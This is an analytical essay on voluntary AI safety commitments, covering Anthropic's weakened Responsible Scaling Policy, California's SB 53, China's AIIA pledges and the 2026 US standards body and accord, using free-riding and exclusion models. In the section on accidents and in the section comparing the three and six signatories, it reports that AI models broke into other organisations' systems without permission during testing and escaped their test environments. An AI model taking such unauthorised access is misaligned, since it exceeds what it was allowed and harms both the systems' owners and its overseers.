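A company can also publish a framework and later weaken it. The clearest example is Anthropic, which published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023.

The policy consisted of if-then rules. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic would not train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards were not ready.

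Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Several stronger measures, including security good enough to stop a government from stealing a model, have become recommendations.

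Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high either.
- Governments had moved slowly and had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.
- Some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build alone.

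Competition was behind much of this. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic argues in its policy that if careful developers stop and others do not, the least careful will set the pace.

This reasoning partly matches the free-riding model, in which firms do extra work only to benefit their partners. A company that would be pausing alone has no partners, so the model predicts that it will do no more than an outsider. But in the ten-firm example, a firm that does extra work alone still reduces the danger for everyone, at a loss to itself. Anthropic makes the stronger claim that a lone pause could leave the world less safe. Whether it would depends on how much safer Anthropic is than the companies that would overtake it, and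 Anthropic is not a neutral judge of that.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, agreed that the collective problem was real but thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A company that breaks a promise to pause will probably attract more scrutiny from the public, and perhaps from regulators, than one that publishes a report admitting that the risk is too high and releases the model anyway. They also argued that if only collective action can solve the problem, as Anthropic argued, the company should be pushing harder for regulation.

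Even so, their overall view of the policy improved as they studied it. They thought it better to admit that a promise was unrealistic than to keep it on paper and ignore it. Anthropic also added duties, including a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. An outside expert must review the report in some circumstances, but Anthropic mostly judges its own progress.

The old promise was also weaker than many people believed. A footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent protection. The first version limited this to an extreme emergency, and the second widened the exception. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, likewise wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, though it was easy to get the impression that it could not.

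The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were harsher, and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Other companies also made their promises depend on their competitors. In its February 2025 framework, published just in time for the Seoul deadline, Google warned that it might not adopt some of the measures unless others did the same. OpenAI's April 2025 framework also allowed it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. The institute found that Meta, too, had weakened its commitment to pause.

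It is debatable whether any of this broke the Seoul Commitments, which provide no one to settle such disputes. Signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model that is too dangerous, with no exception for when competitors are reckless. But the clause allowing signatories to change their approaches covers every numbered paragraph, including the one with this promise, and Anthropic published its change and its reasons. A critic could answer that a company may change how it keeps risks below its thresholds, but not whether it does so.

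Anthropic did not have to withdraw its signature, and no other company has withdrawn either. The list of signatories therefore stays the same length or grows while the signatories' promises shrink. To notice the change, an outsider has to compare successive versions of each document, and new versions can appear quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through four more versions between April and 8 July.

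By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all said they could support slowing or pausing development, but only if other leading companies, including Chinese ones, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. None of them specified what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it could end.

### When publishing became law

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, made part of the Seoul promise a legal duty. A large frontier developer must write a framework, publish it on its website and, as METR quotes the law, "implement" and "comply with" it. The law applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation.

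The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York and Illinois have passed laws with similar provisions.

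SB 53 therefore adds a common definition of catastrophe and a penalty, both of which the Seoul text lacks. Each company still chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, so there is no common point at which companies must stop. A company may also amend its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification.

Every company the law covers can be fined for breaking its own framework, which also gives it a reason to promise less. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It did not cite the law as a reason, and it now meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so the timing may be a coincidence.

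SB 53 probably does little about free-riding among the Seoul signatories. It mainly affects large companies that had already published frameworks, such as Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Most of the eight signatories that had not published one are too small to be covered or have not trained a large enough model. A framework is also no longer evidence that a covered company is cooperating voluntarily, because the law has required one since January 2026.

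### Did signing change what companies did?

If the Commitments were broad but shallow, most signatories should have done little beyond what they would have done anyway. The best evidence against this is when they published their safety frameworks. Three of the original 16 already had one when they signed. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, and Google followed four days before the Seoul summit, perhaps with the summit in mind. Of the other 13, seven produced at least a draft by the deadline.

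Six of those seven (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI) published their frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025. That timing is hard to explain without the Paris deadline. The companies may have expected to need something similar for European regulators, but the relevant obligations under the AI Act did not begin until that August. Without the Commitments, some of these companies would probably not have written a framework, and the others would probably have written theirs later.

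The Seoul Commitments may also have influenced the law. Dan Hendrycks, then an adviser to xAI, predicted in May 2024 that they would help lay the foundation for regulation, and Williams and Freund consider the companies' frameworks a basis for the laws in California, New York and Europe. The frameworks that existed before Seoul may deserve most of the credit, but legislators can more easily require a document that a dozen companies have already published than one that only three have.

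A company can write a framework in a few months without losing sales, but stopping work on a dangerous model could make it lose its position in the market. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta have since qualified their promise to hold back such models. This is the pattern Barrett described for treaties, with companies keeping the promise that was easy to keep and loosening the harder one before it could bind them.

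Anthropic, one of the signatories, credits its safety policy with pushing it to develop better filters for dangerous biological requests, which it put into use in May 2025. The policy predates the Seoul Commitments, so the filters are not evidence that signing made a difference. Government orders have proved more forceful. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public in June 2026, having judged it safe enough with the safeguards it had. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the model suspended on national security grounds, according to the Future of Life Institute.

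## The Chinese industry commitments of December 2024

Zhipu was the only Chinese developer to sign the Seoul Commitments in May 2024, although the organisers had approached others. In December 2024, Zhipu and 16 other Chinese companies signed similar promises in China. The industry body that recruited them has close ties to a government ministry, so the companies may have had reasons to sign that neither economic model includes.

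### Why only Zhipu signed in Seoul

The companies that stayed out have given no known public explanation, though some of their leaders were clearly worried about the technology. Neither Baichuan nor Moonshot has signed the Seoul Commitments. In June 2024, a month after the summit, Baichuan's chief executive compared artificial general intelligence to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction. Moonshot's chief executive raised the possibility that a model might have intentions of its own. Both remarks appear in *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review by Concordia AI, an organisation that follows Chinese AI safety closely.

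The terms of the Seoul text may have discouraged some companies from signing. Singer suggested that red lines, meaning limits a model must not cross, could seem too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show that it welcomed AI after an earlier crackdown on technology companies. He was explaining the wording of the later Chinese commitments, but the same concern might have applied to the Seoul text.

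Chinese developers also need their government's permission to release many of their products. Under rules issued in July 2023, a company must register any public chatbot or image generator, let regulators test the model, and get approval from both provincial and national authorities before release. Such a company would want to know what its regulators thought before making promises to the British and South Korean governments. Zhipu did sign, which suggests that there was no general ban on signing.

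A Chinese version of the pledge may have made the foreign one easier to accept. Singer noted that ideas last longer in Chinese policy if people can trace them to Chinese roots. China launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the international declaration at Bletchley Park in November 2023. MiniMax and 01.AI also signed the Chinese pledge first, then joined the Seoul list six weeks later.

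### The institute behind the pledge

China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) dates from 2017. New America's *Translation* (2019) described its membership as a "who's who" of top Chinese technology firms and universities. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, runs the alliance's secretariat.

CAICT is also central to setting national AI standards and evaluating model safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. A company that refused to sign would therefore be turning down an institute that helps write the standards for its products.

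AIIA's earlier work gave companies another reason to take part. It published a draft pledge on self-discipline in May 2019. According to Singer, its recommendations from 2019 and 2020 became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that expected this to happen again could sign early, influence the eventual rules and have less to change when they took effect.

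### Who signed

The China AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) released its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* on 24 December 2024. The document names the following 17 companies, grouped here by their main business.

| Type of company | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Large technology companies | Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, ByteDance (through its cloud business, Volcano Engine), Huawei, Tencent |
| Start-ups building large language models | 01.AI, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu |
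| Older AI companies | Fourth Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii, SenseTime |
| Security and telecoms | 360 Security Technology, China Mobile, China Telecom's AI subsidiary |

Only 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu have signed both these commitments and the Seoul text.

Moonshot is the most important absentee, because its models were already competing with OpenAI's o1 by January 2025. Baichuan, StepFun and ModelBest are also absent. It is unclear whether CAICT invited any of the four. Zhu Yibo, a StepFun co-founder, signed the Shanghai Consensus, a July 2025 statement by scientists and other experts that called for red lines whose observance others could verify. He may have been speaking only for himself, but his signature is good evidence that someone at StepFun cared about the danger.

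In 2026 the technology research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed nine leading Chinese developers, which serve here as the eligible pool: Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai (Zhipu). Seven of the nine (78 per cent) had signed the AIIA Commitments. Only MiniMax and Z.ai had signed in Seoul. The review is nearly two years too late to show who was eligible in 2024, but its selection of developers did not depend on which commitments they had signed.

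### How the text compares with Seoul

The two documents address many of the same topics, and Singer found some identical language in them. He concluded that the Seoul text had probably inspired the Chinese one directly.

| Subject | Seoul Commitments | AIIA Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams | Assign responsibilities and resources for managing risk | Name a leader for AI safety and set up specialised teams |
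| Testing | Red-team frontier models for severe and novel threats | Red-team models before release or update |
| Data | No separate promise | Look for corrupted training data; encrypt operational data and restrict access to it |
| Infrastructure | Protect unreleased models from theft | Monitor hardware and software, simulate attacks regularly and plan for incidents |
| Transparency | Publish a safety framework by February 2025; report what models can and cannot do | Disclose safety measures; describe what models can and cannot do, and their risks |
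| Research | Study the risks of frontier AI to society | Study the risks of new uses such as AI agents and robots; share the findings |
| Stopping | Do not develop or deploy a model if its risk cannot be kept below the threshold | No promise |

The last row shows the most important difference. The AIIA signatories promised to set "realistic safety risk baselines", the closest thing to a threshold in the text. The text does not define a baseline, require a company to do anything specific if a model fails to meet one, or set a deadline for any of the promises.

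The testing promises also differ in purpose. The Chinese text emphasises how reliably a model performs in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. For example, a company could test whether its model gives sound medical advice without testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

The AIIA text goes further than the Seoul text in other ways. Its promises on data and infrastructure are more detailed, and they apply to AI models generally, so Megvii or iFlytek cannot avoid them by saying it has no frontier model. Signatories also promised "appropriate safety measures" for open-source releases, which the Seoul text does not mention separately. That promise matters for companies such as DeepSeek that let anyone download their models, though each company decides what is appropriate.

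The depth of the pledge varied by company. Those with public chatbots already had to pass a government safety assessment, so part of the testing promise was shallow for them. But that assessment focused on political content, discrimination and commercial violations, so a company that had tested only for those would have had to do more. A start-up without a safety team would have had to create one.

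The AIIA text does not require a published safety framework, so signing it did little to close the gap with American developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited five companies, all American, with publishing and updating fuller frameworks. The closest Chinese equivalent is a framework that the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It sets red lines for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI systems that copy themselves. The laboratory and Concordia AI used it to evaluate 18 models, but it does not bind any company.

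### What the signatories disclosed

CAICT asked the signatories to send it details by 15 March 2025, including how they had organised their safety teams and what data they used for testing. It cited the frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic and encouraged companies to share their own methods for evaluating risk, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

The results appeared in July 2025 on a website run by CAICT and AIIA, as brief summaries of 43 common practices. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) found them fairly generic, with little detail on what any one company did, so readers could not use them to check whether DeepSeek, for example, had set up a proper safety team.

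CAICT may know more than it has published, because the companies report to it. The Seoul Commitments have no office that collects reports from every signatory. Reporting to CAICT could make it harder for companies to free-ride within the Chinese coalition, but only if CAICT checks the reports and acts when companies fall short. The Chinese commitments include no binding enforcement.

SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that the nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and only nine had one by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

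These figures do not measure how well the signatories have kept the commitments, because the count starts more than three years before the commitments were made and includes two companies that never signed. Companies may also have run tests without publishing the results, and the signatories of the AIIA text agreed to describe risks, not to publish scores. Still, a company that took the promise of transparency seriously would probably have published more.

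### The disputed second round

On 26 July 2025, CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, and representatives of three other institutions presented a revised text at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It appeared under the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of universities, state-backed laboratories and government think tanks. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes CnAISDA's main function as representing China in international AI discussions.

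The first five commitments stayed essentially the same. The sixth no longer mentioned agents or robots but added a promise to assess how people might misuse AI in high-risk situations. A new seventh commitment covered international cooperation, including the exchange of good practices for managing risk.

The website listed five new signatories at about the same time, bringing the total to 22: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. None was a leading developer of general-purpose models, so they added little to the pledge's coverage of frontier developers.

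In October 2025, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) described DeepSeek and other key companies as "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments". If DeepSeek had refused the new terms, that refusal would be a small example of what the free-riding model predicts when an agreement's terms become more demanding.

A reply published below the article called it "highly misleading". The reply said that the supposed second round was AIIA's plan for future work, so companies had not signed it yet, and that DeepSeek and other major companies had just disclosed how they carried out the original commitments.

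The announcement and text of CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) mostly support the reply. The framework is written on behalf of CnAISDA's members, and CnAISDA had no companies among its founding members. The text carries no company signatures, so the lack of DeepSeek's is not evidence that DeepSeek refused to sign. Concordia AI also describes the five newcomers as joining the original 17, which include DeepSeek.

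The document consists of seven promises and a short introduction, so "work plan" is not quite the right description either. Alongside it, CAICT did say that it would use disclosure and testing to help the signatory companies put the framework into practice. It remains unclear whether the 22 companies have accepted the changed sixth commitment and the new seventh one, or only the December 2024 text.

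### More pledges in 2026

In 2026 Chinese industry bodies concentrated on AI agents. Thirteen companies signed agent safety commitments led by AIIA in early February, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. In July the China Internet Association released a pact on how agents should protect personal information, and Baidu was among the participants, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026).

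CAICT then led 20 founding organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, in a convention on agent development. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) describes eight measures. Some concern security and users' rights, and others would build shared infrastructure for connecting agents, make different companies' systems compatible and speed up the use of agents in industry.

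The convention of November 2026 is closer to the associations in Bloch's model than the AIIA Commitments are. Common technical standards could lower the founders' costs, putting competitors that could not use the standards at a disadvantage. But the convention also promises fair access to basic agent technology, so the founders may not intend to keep the benefits to themselves.

CAICT has also begun to fill one of the gaps in the 2024 text. In February 2026 it added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for AI models. The tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these risks. CAICT has usually published results without naming the models, so the results are of limited use for holding a particular signatory to its promises.

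Companies outside the pledge have also done safety work. In the autumn of 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter covered a new safety department at ByteDance and a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. It also covered steps to curb offensive hacking by Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, which never signed. A missing signature is therefore a poor guide to whether a Chinese company does any safety work.

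### Was this Bloch's second group?

Chinese developers probably could not have joined the Forum, and they then made a pledge together. The AIIA coalition looks more like the second group in Bloch's model than any other candidate so far, because it includes most of the serious competitors that the Forum leaves out.

The sizes of the two groups do not fit the model, though. If we treat the Forum's six members and the seven leading Chinese developers that signed the AIIA Commitments as an industry of 13, each Forum member scores −1 and each Chinese developer 13 on the scale used earlier for Bloch's model. The Forum's members would do best in a group of ten, where each would score 31. They could reach that size by admitting four of the Chinese developers, but they have not admitted any. The costs and profits in the model therefore do not explain why the division follows national borders.

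Exclusion does not explain the Seoul list either, because the organisers approached Chinese companies and three eventually signed. The AIIA coalition has not acted like an exclusive group, since it kept adding companies, published its common practices, and promised in a revised text to share experience with other countries.

### How much political pressure would it take?

Politics explains the national division better. American companies have security reasons for keeping Chinese rivals out of the Forum, and Chinese companies have good reason to prefer a pledge that their own government supports. The same division appeared in September 2026, when Amodei proposed slowing frontier development worldwide and an analyst at the research group Omdia said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms. China meanwhile issued its own updated framework on AI risks, according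 to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

A state-backed sponsor also changes a firm's incentive to free-ride. In the ten-firm example, suppose a pledge requires each firm to raise its safety effort from 1 unit to 1.5. A firm that complies gets a net benefit of 13.875, while one that refuses while the other nine comply gets 14. Refusing gains a firm only 0.125, so even mild disapproval from a ministry could make every firm sign. If the pledge required 10 units from each firm, refusing would gain a firm 40.5.

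CAICT would therefore have needed very little pressure to get companies to commit to appointing safety teams and testing their models. The same pressure might not have been enough to get them to promise to abandon a dangerous model, which may be one reason the text contains no such promise.

Whether CAICT applied any pressure is unknown. Moonshot and StepFun stayed out and were still among China's leading developers in 2026, so if CAICT invited them, refusing cannot have done them much harm. The companies that signed may have done so because they agreed with the commitments or wanted a say in future regulation.

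### Similar promises on two lists

The two pledges can also be seen as two versions of one broad agreement. Singer pointed out that most companies building powerful generative models had signed at least one of them. Of the 17 companies considered here (the eight used earlier for the Forum and the nine leading Chinese developers), all but Moonshot and StepFun have signed at least one.

This fits the free-riding model's prediction that nearly everyone will join an agreement that requires little. Politics may have determined which version a company signed, while the modest terms made it easy to sign one of them. But the versions are similar only in their easier promises. Ten of the 17 companies promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model they could not make safe enough. Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent signed only the Chinese text, which does not include that promise.

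## September 2026: a standards body of three and an accord of six

The agreements of 2023 and 2024 had different terms and different sponsors in different countries, so it is hard to tell which of these differences determined who joined. The two coalitions of September 2026 are easier to compare because both took shape in the same month among the leading American developers. One was a standards body that would probably be expensive to run, and the other was an accord that cost almost nothing to sign. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic took part in both, while Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed only the accord.

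The standards body and the accord differed in more than cost, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of cost. The standards body grew out of a proposal by the head of Google DeepMind, while Meta's chief executive reportedly drafted the accord, and the president signed only the accord. It is also unclear whether the three planners of the standards body had invited anyone else.

### Accidents, alarm and a stalled order

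The break-in at Hugging Face in July was the best known of several accidents. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission during testing, and Meta also disclosed a testing incident, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). In September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". When Amodei called for a slowdown a few days later, Musk, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him, The Straits Times reported. Trump dismissed such warnings as "hoaxes".

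Trump had already signed an executive order that lets the federal government see the most advanced models 30 days before their release, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. An earlier proposal set the period at 90 days. In August the White House, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others reviewed a voluntary framework for evaluating models, but the White House would not publish it. In Fortune (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

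Another draft order would have created a regulator. Hassabis had proposed one in July, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers under Securities and Exchange Commission supervision. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, preferred something like the Motion Picture Association, which rates films without direct government enforcement. He complained that the FINRA approach would leave models "lined up in a queue" for approval and said that Musk backed his version, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026). Industry would have run the regulator in either case (Constantin, *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, 2026).

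### Who stopped the regulator?

Accounts differ on why the order stalled, and all rely on unnamed sources. 李, citing a report in The Information, attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Stan, citing the same report, attributes it to a lack of support inside the Trump administration.

Zuckerberg's part is also in dispute. Hadas Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, wrote that he had reportedly advised Trump against the idea. The News International relayed a milder account, which Business Insider got from a senior White House official. In that account, Trump telephoned Zuckerberg during the week of 17 August, and Zuckerberg did not ask him to drop the plan but argued that the regulator's appointees should share Trump's light-touch approach. The difference may not have mattered much to Meta,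 since a regulator whose leaders disliked regulation would have been nearly as good for the company as having no regulator.

According to 李, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three were already discussing such a body before Amodei's 12 September call for a slowdown. OpenAI publicly confirmed the work on 15 September.

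### What the Standards Authority would do

The Standards Authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and certify independent auditors. 李 adds a fourth task, settling how developers should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made. That would fill a gap in the Seoul Commitments, under which each company decides what its promises require.

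The working group had not decided whether the Standards Authority should also test models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing of advanced models. Some members doubted that the center had the resources to keep up and wanted tests beyond those it already runs.

Most of the cost depends on that decision. Hassabis wanted substantial funding so that the body could hire first-rate technical staff and pay for the computing power for large-scale testing. A body that only wrote standards and certified auditors might cost its members little more than the Forum does. The Standards Authority is therefore the expensive coalition in this comparison only if it tests models or its standards require a lot of extra work.

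The group was considering people from both parties to lead it. They included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to the Commerce Department's testing center. The group had not yet approached some of the candidates. If it appoints well-known figures from both parties, a future government might find it easier to accept as a partner.

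Enforcement is the largest gap in the plan. American law requires most brokers that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them. A broker therefore can't save money by staying out, and a serious offender can lose its business. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes a body without government oversight, so the body would presumably have no such power. It could withhold approval from a company, but that would matter only if customers, insurers or governments came to expect approval.

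### Why Microsoft is not among the planners

Microsoft's absence from the Standards Authority is surprising because it helped found the Forum with the same three companies. It is unclear from the reports whether the planners invited Microsoft to take part.

Microsoft does not seem to object to outsiders testing its models. Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's center assess early versions of their models before release, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Microsoft also took part in the White House's review of its evaluation framework in August.

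A simpler explanation is that the White House put its request to Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. If so, the government had more influence on the group's size than the companies did. These three also have the most advanced models, and a small group can agree on a draft faster than a large one. Microsoft might then join later.

Microsoft may also have had less need to join. It sells OpenAI's models to its own customers, so it could benefit from the standards through OpenAI without paying for them directly. That would be only partial free-riding, since OpenAI's share of the costs would slightly reduce the value of Microsoft's stake.

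### Would it shut out open models?

Some people in the industry worry that the Standards Authority could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers that let anyone download their models. The three planners all mainly sell access to models they run themselves, and they might write standards that suit that business. A company that runs its own model can see when a customer misuses it, so a strict rule on reporting incidents could be routine for that company. A developer whose model runs on other people's computers cannot see misuse there and could find the same rule impossible to follow.

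The plan, as 李 describes it, partly addresses this worry. The planners do not expect to include Meta or many open-model developers in the first round of evaluations, and would bring them in only if their models reached a capability threshold. So a small open-model developer would have no new costs at first.

But the Standards Authority would also set the threshold. An exemption from testing would not give a company a vote on the rules, so it does not answer Gomez's complaint about who writes them. A developer that reached the threshold in 2028 might have to meet standards that its competitors had written two years earlier. Approval could also become a selling point, in which case companies outside the first round would lose customers even though no rule applied to them.

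李 reported that a person who had worked with the Forum was sceptical for another reason: companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up a new organisation, which does not necessarily solve the problem. The Forum's founders had also promised to develop shared standards, so the planners might have to explain why a second body with half of the Forum's members would do better.

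### The four points of the accord

Trump and the six companies signed the accord on 29 September, five days after The Information described the plans for the Standards Authority. The "Super Intelligence" in its title is Trump's preferred term for AI. According to Mascellino, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
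- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices. They acknowledged in the text that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the agreement creates no legal duties. It included no penalties, and it had no timetable when the companies signed it.

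How much of this was new depended on the company. OpenAI has had a board committee on safety since 2024, so the fourth point required little change there unless that committee was not independent enough. All six signatories had already published safety frameworks, most of which describe some internal controls. The largest addition was probably an outside audit of whether the controls work. An independent board committee may achieve less at Meta, where Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, than at a company whose directors can dismiss the chief executive.

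The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. Basu reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump thought it would be very hard for outsiders to inspect such complex models. That is an odd argument for the accord, because its third point is an outside audit.

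### Meta's draft

Zuckerberg had the idea for the accord at a state dinner for President Xi Jinping the week before the signing. He was sitting next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and the two discussed it, according to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026). Zuckerberg then talked to Huang about principles for the executives' next meeting with Trump, and circulated a draft before the lunch where the executives signed it. Huang helped win support among the guests.

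*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Ashley Gold, 2026) first reported the story, citing an unnamed source. Two more people confirmed it to Semafor, and five told Politico much the same thing, so the account is better supported than the reports of what Zuckerberg said to Trump in August. Two of Politico's sources also said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

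The two executives who reportedly opposed a government-backed regulator therefore helped produce the agreement that followed. They may have wanted to show that the industry could act without a regulator, and they may also have wanted a say in safety standards. Meta and Nvidia had no known part in planning the Standards Authority, but under the accord they attend regular meetings on safety standards with the three companies that planned the Authority.

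Zuckerberg described the accord as something "that the whole industry could come to". If he meant it, membership was open, and he had an interest in keeping the terms easy enough for every participant to accept.

### Two guests who did not sign

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, were both at the lunch where the other executives agreed to the text, but neither company signed. Microsoft could therefore probably have signed if it had wanted to. Whether the White House left Amazon out is less clear, because Bezos stopped being its chief executive in 2021 and may not have been there to speak for the company.

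Neither company is known to have given a public reason or to have signed since. Several explanations are possible, but none is very convincing.

Both companies are better known for selling computing power and other developers' models than for their own models, so they may have decided that an accord on frontier models did not apply to them. But Nvidia signed even though it is mainly a chipmaker. The accord already covers many of the models the two companies sell, because OpenAI and Anthropic, in which the two have invested, signed it. Their own signatures would therefore have added less than Meta's did.

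They could also have disliked how a competitor produced the text, which went from a dinner conversation to a signed agreement in about a week. A company that takes its promises seriously might want more time to decide whether its board can oversee an outside audit.

A general dislike of voluntary pledges does not explain Microsoft's absence. On 4 December 2026 King Charles presented the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for keeping AI under human control. According to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), they are meant to encourage a "human-centred" approach, not to set up a system of regulation. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) cites the BBC for a list of signatories that includes Microsoft. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal,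 2026) reports that the principles have no list of signatories but that people from both Microsoft and Amazon agreed to them. By either account, Microsoft accepted a set of general promises two months after passing over a more specific set.

### Do three and six fit the free-riding model?

At first sight the two numbers fit very well, with three companies in the demanding coalition and six in the undemanding one.

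The ten-firm example shows why a small promise attracts so many more firms than a large one. Half a unit of extra safety effort costs a firm 0.125, as in the calculation for the Chinese pledge. Each member of a three-firm coalition supplies two extra units, which cost it 2, sixteen times as much, because the cost rises with the square of the extra effort. A company might accept the smaller cost to please the president, or to avoid having the only chief executive present who would not sign, but refuse the larger one.

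Six signatories are 75 per cent of the pool of eight used earlier for the Forum, but that pool includes xAI and Nvidia because they signed the accord, which inflates the percentage. Two companies at the lunch stayed out even though the agreement would have cost them very little, and this is more informative than the percentage. The model doesn't explain their absence well unless they expected the audits to cost more than the text suggests.

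The three planners are weaker evidence for the model than they look. The model's limit of three applies to a settled coalition, after every firm has had the chance to join or leave, and the Standards Authority has not opened yet. It may still add members, as the Forum did after its launch. If the White House chose the three companies, as The Information's sources imply, the match with the model may be a coincidence.

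Some companies may also have signed to repair their reputations, much as heavier polluters were more likely to join the chemical industry's Responsible Care program. Three of the accord's six signatories had recently disclosed that their models had gone beyond their test environments. This is weak evidence, because a company that discloses an accident may be more honest than one that does not.

### Or is this a group of leaders setting rules for rivals?

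The Standards Authority also fits parts of the exclusion model. The companies with the most advanced models would write the standards, decide which models need testing and certify the auditors. In Bloch's model, members gain an advantage by lowering their own costs. These companies would benefit more from raising everyone else's costs than from lowering their own, but outsiders would lose in both cases.

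The standards body's size fits Bloch's model less well. In a pool of eight, three insiders score 13 on the scale used earlier if the other five companies stay separate, while five insiders would score 17. If the other five formed a group, the three would score −7, which is worse than if no groups existed. Three companies that wanted only a competitive advantage should therefore be looking for two more members. They may be doing so, since the membership rules are undecided.

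The outsiders' reaction should be better evidence than the coalition's size. A free-rider should be glad to see others form a coalition, but Gomez was not, and by most accounts neither were Zuckerberg and Huang. This suggests they expected to lose from it.

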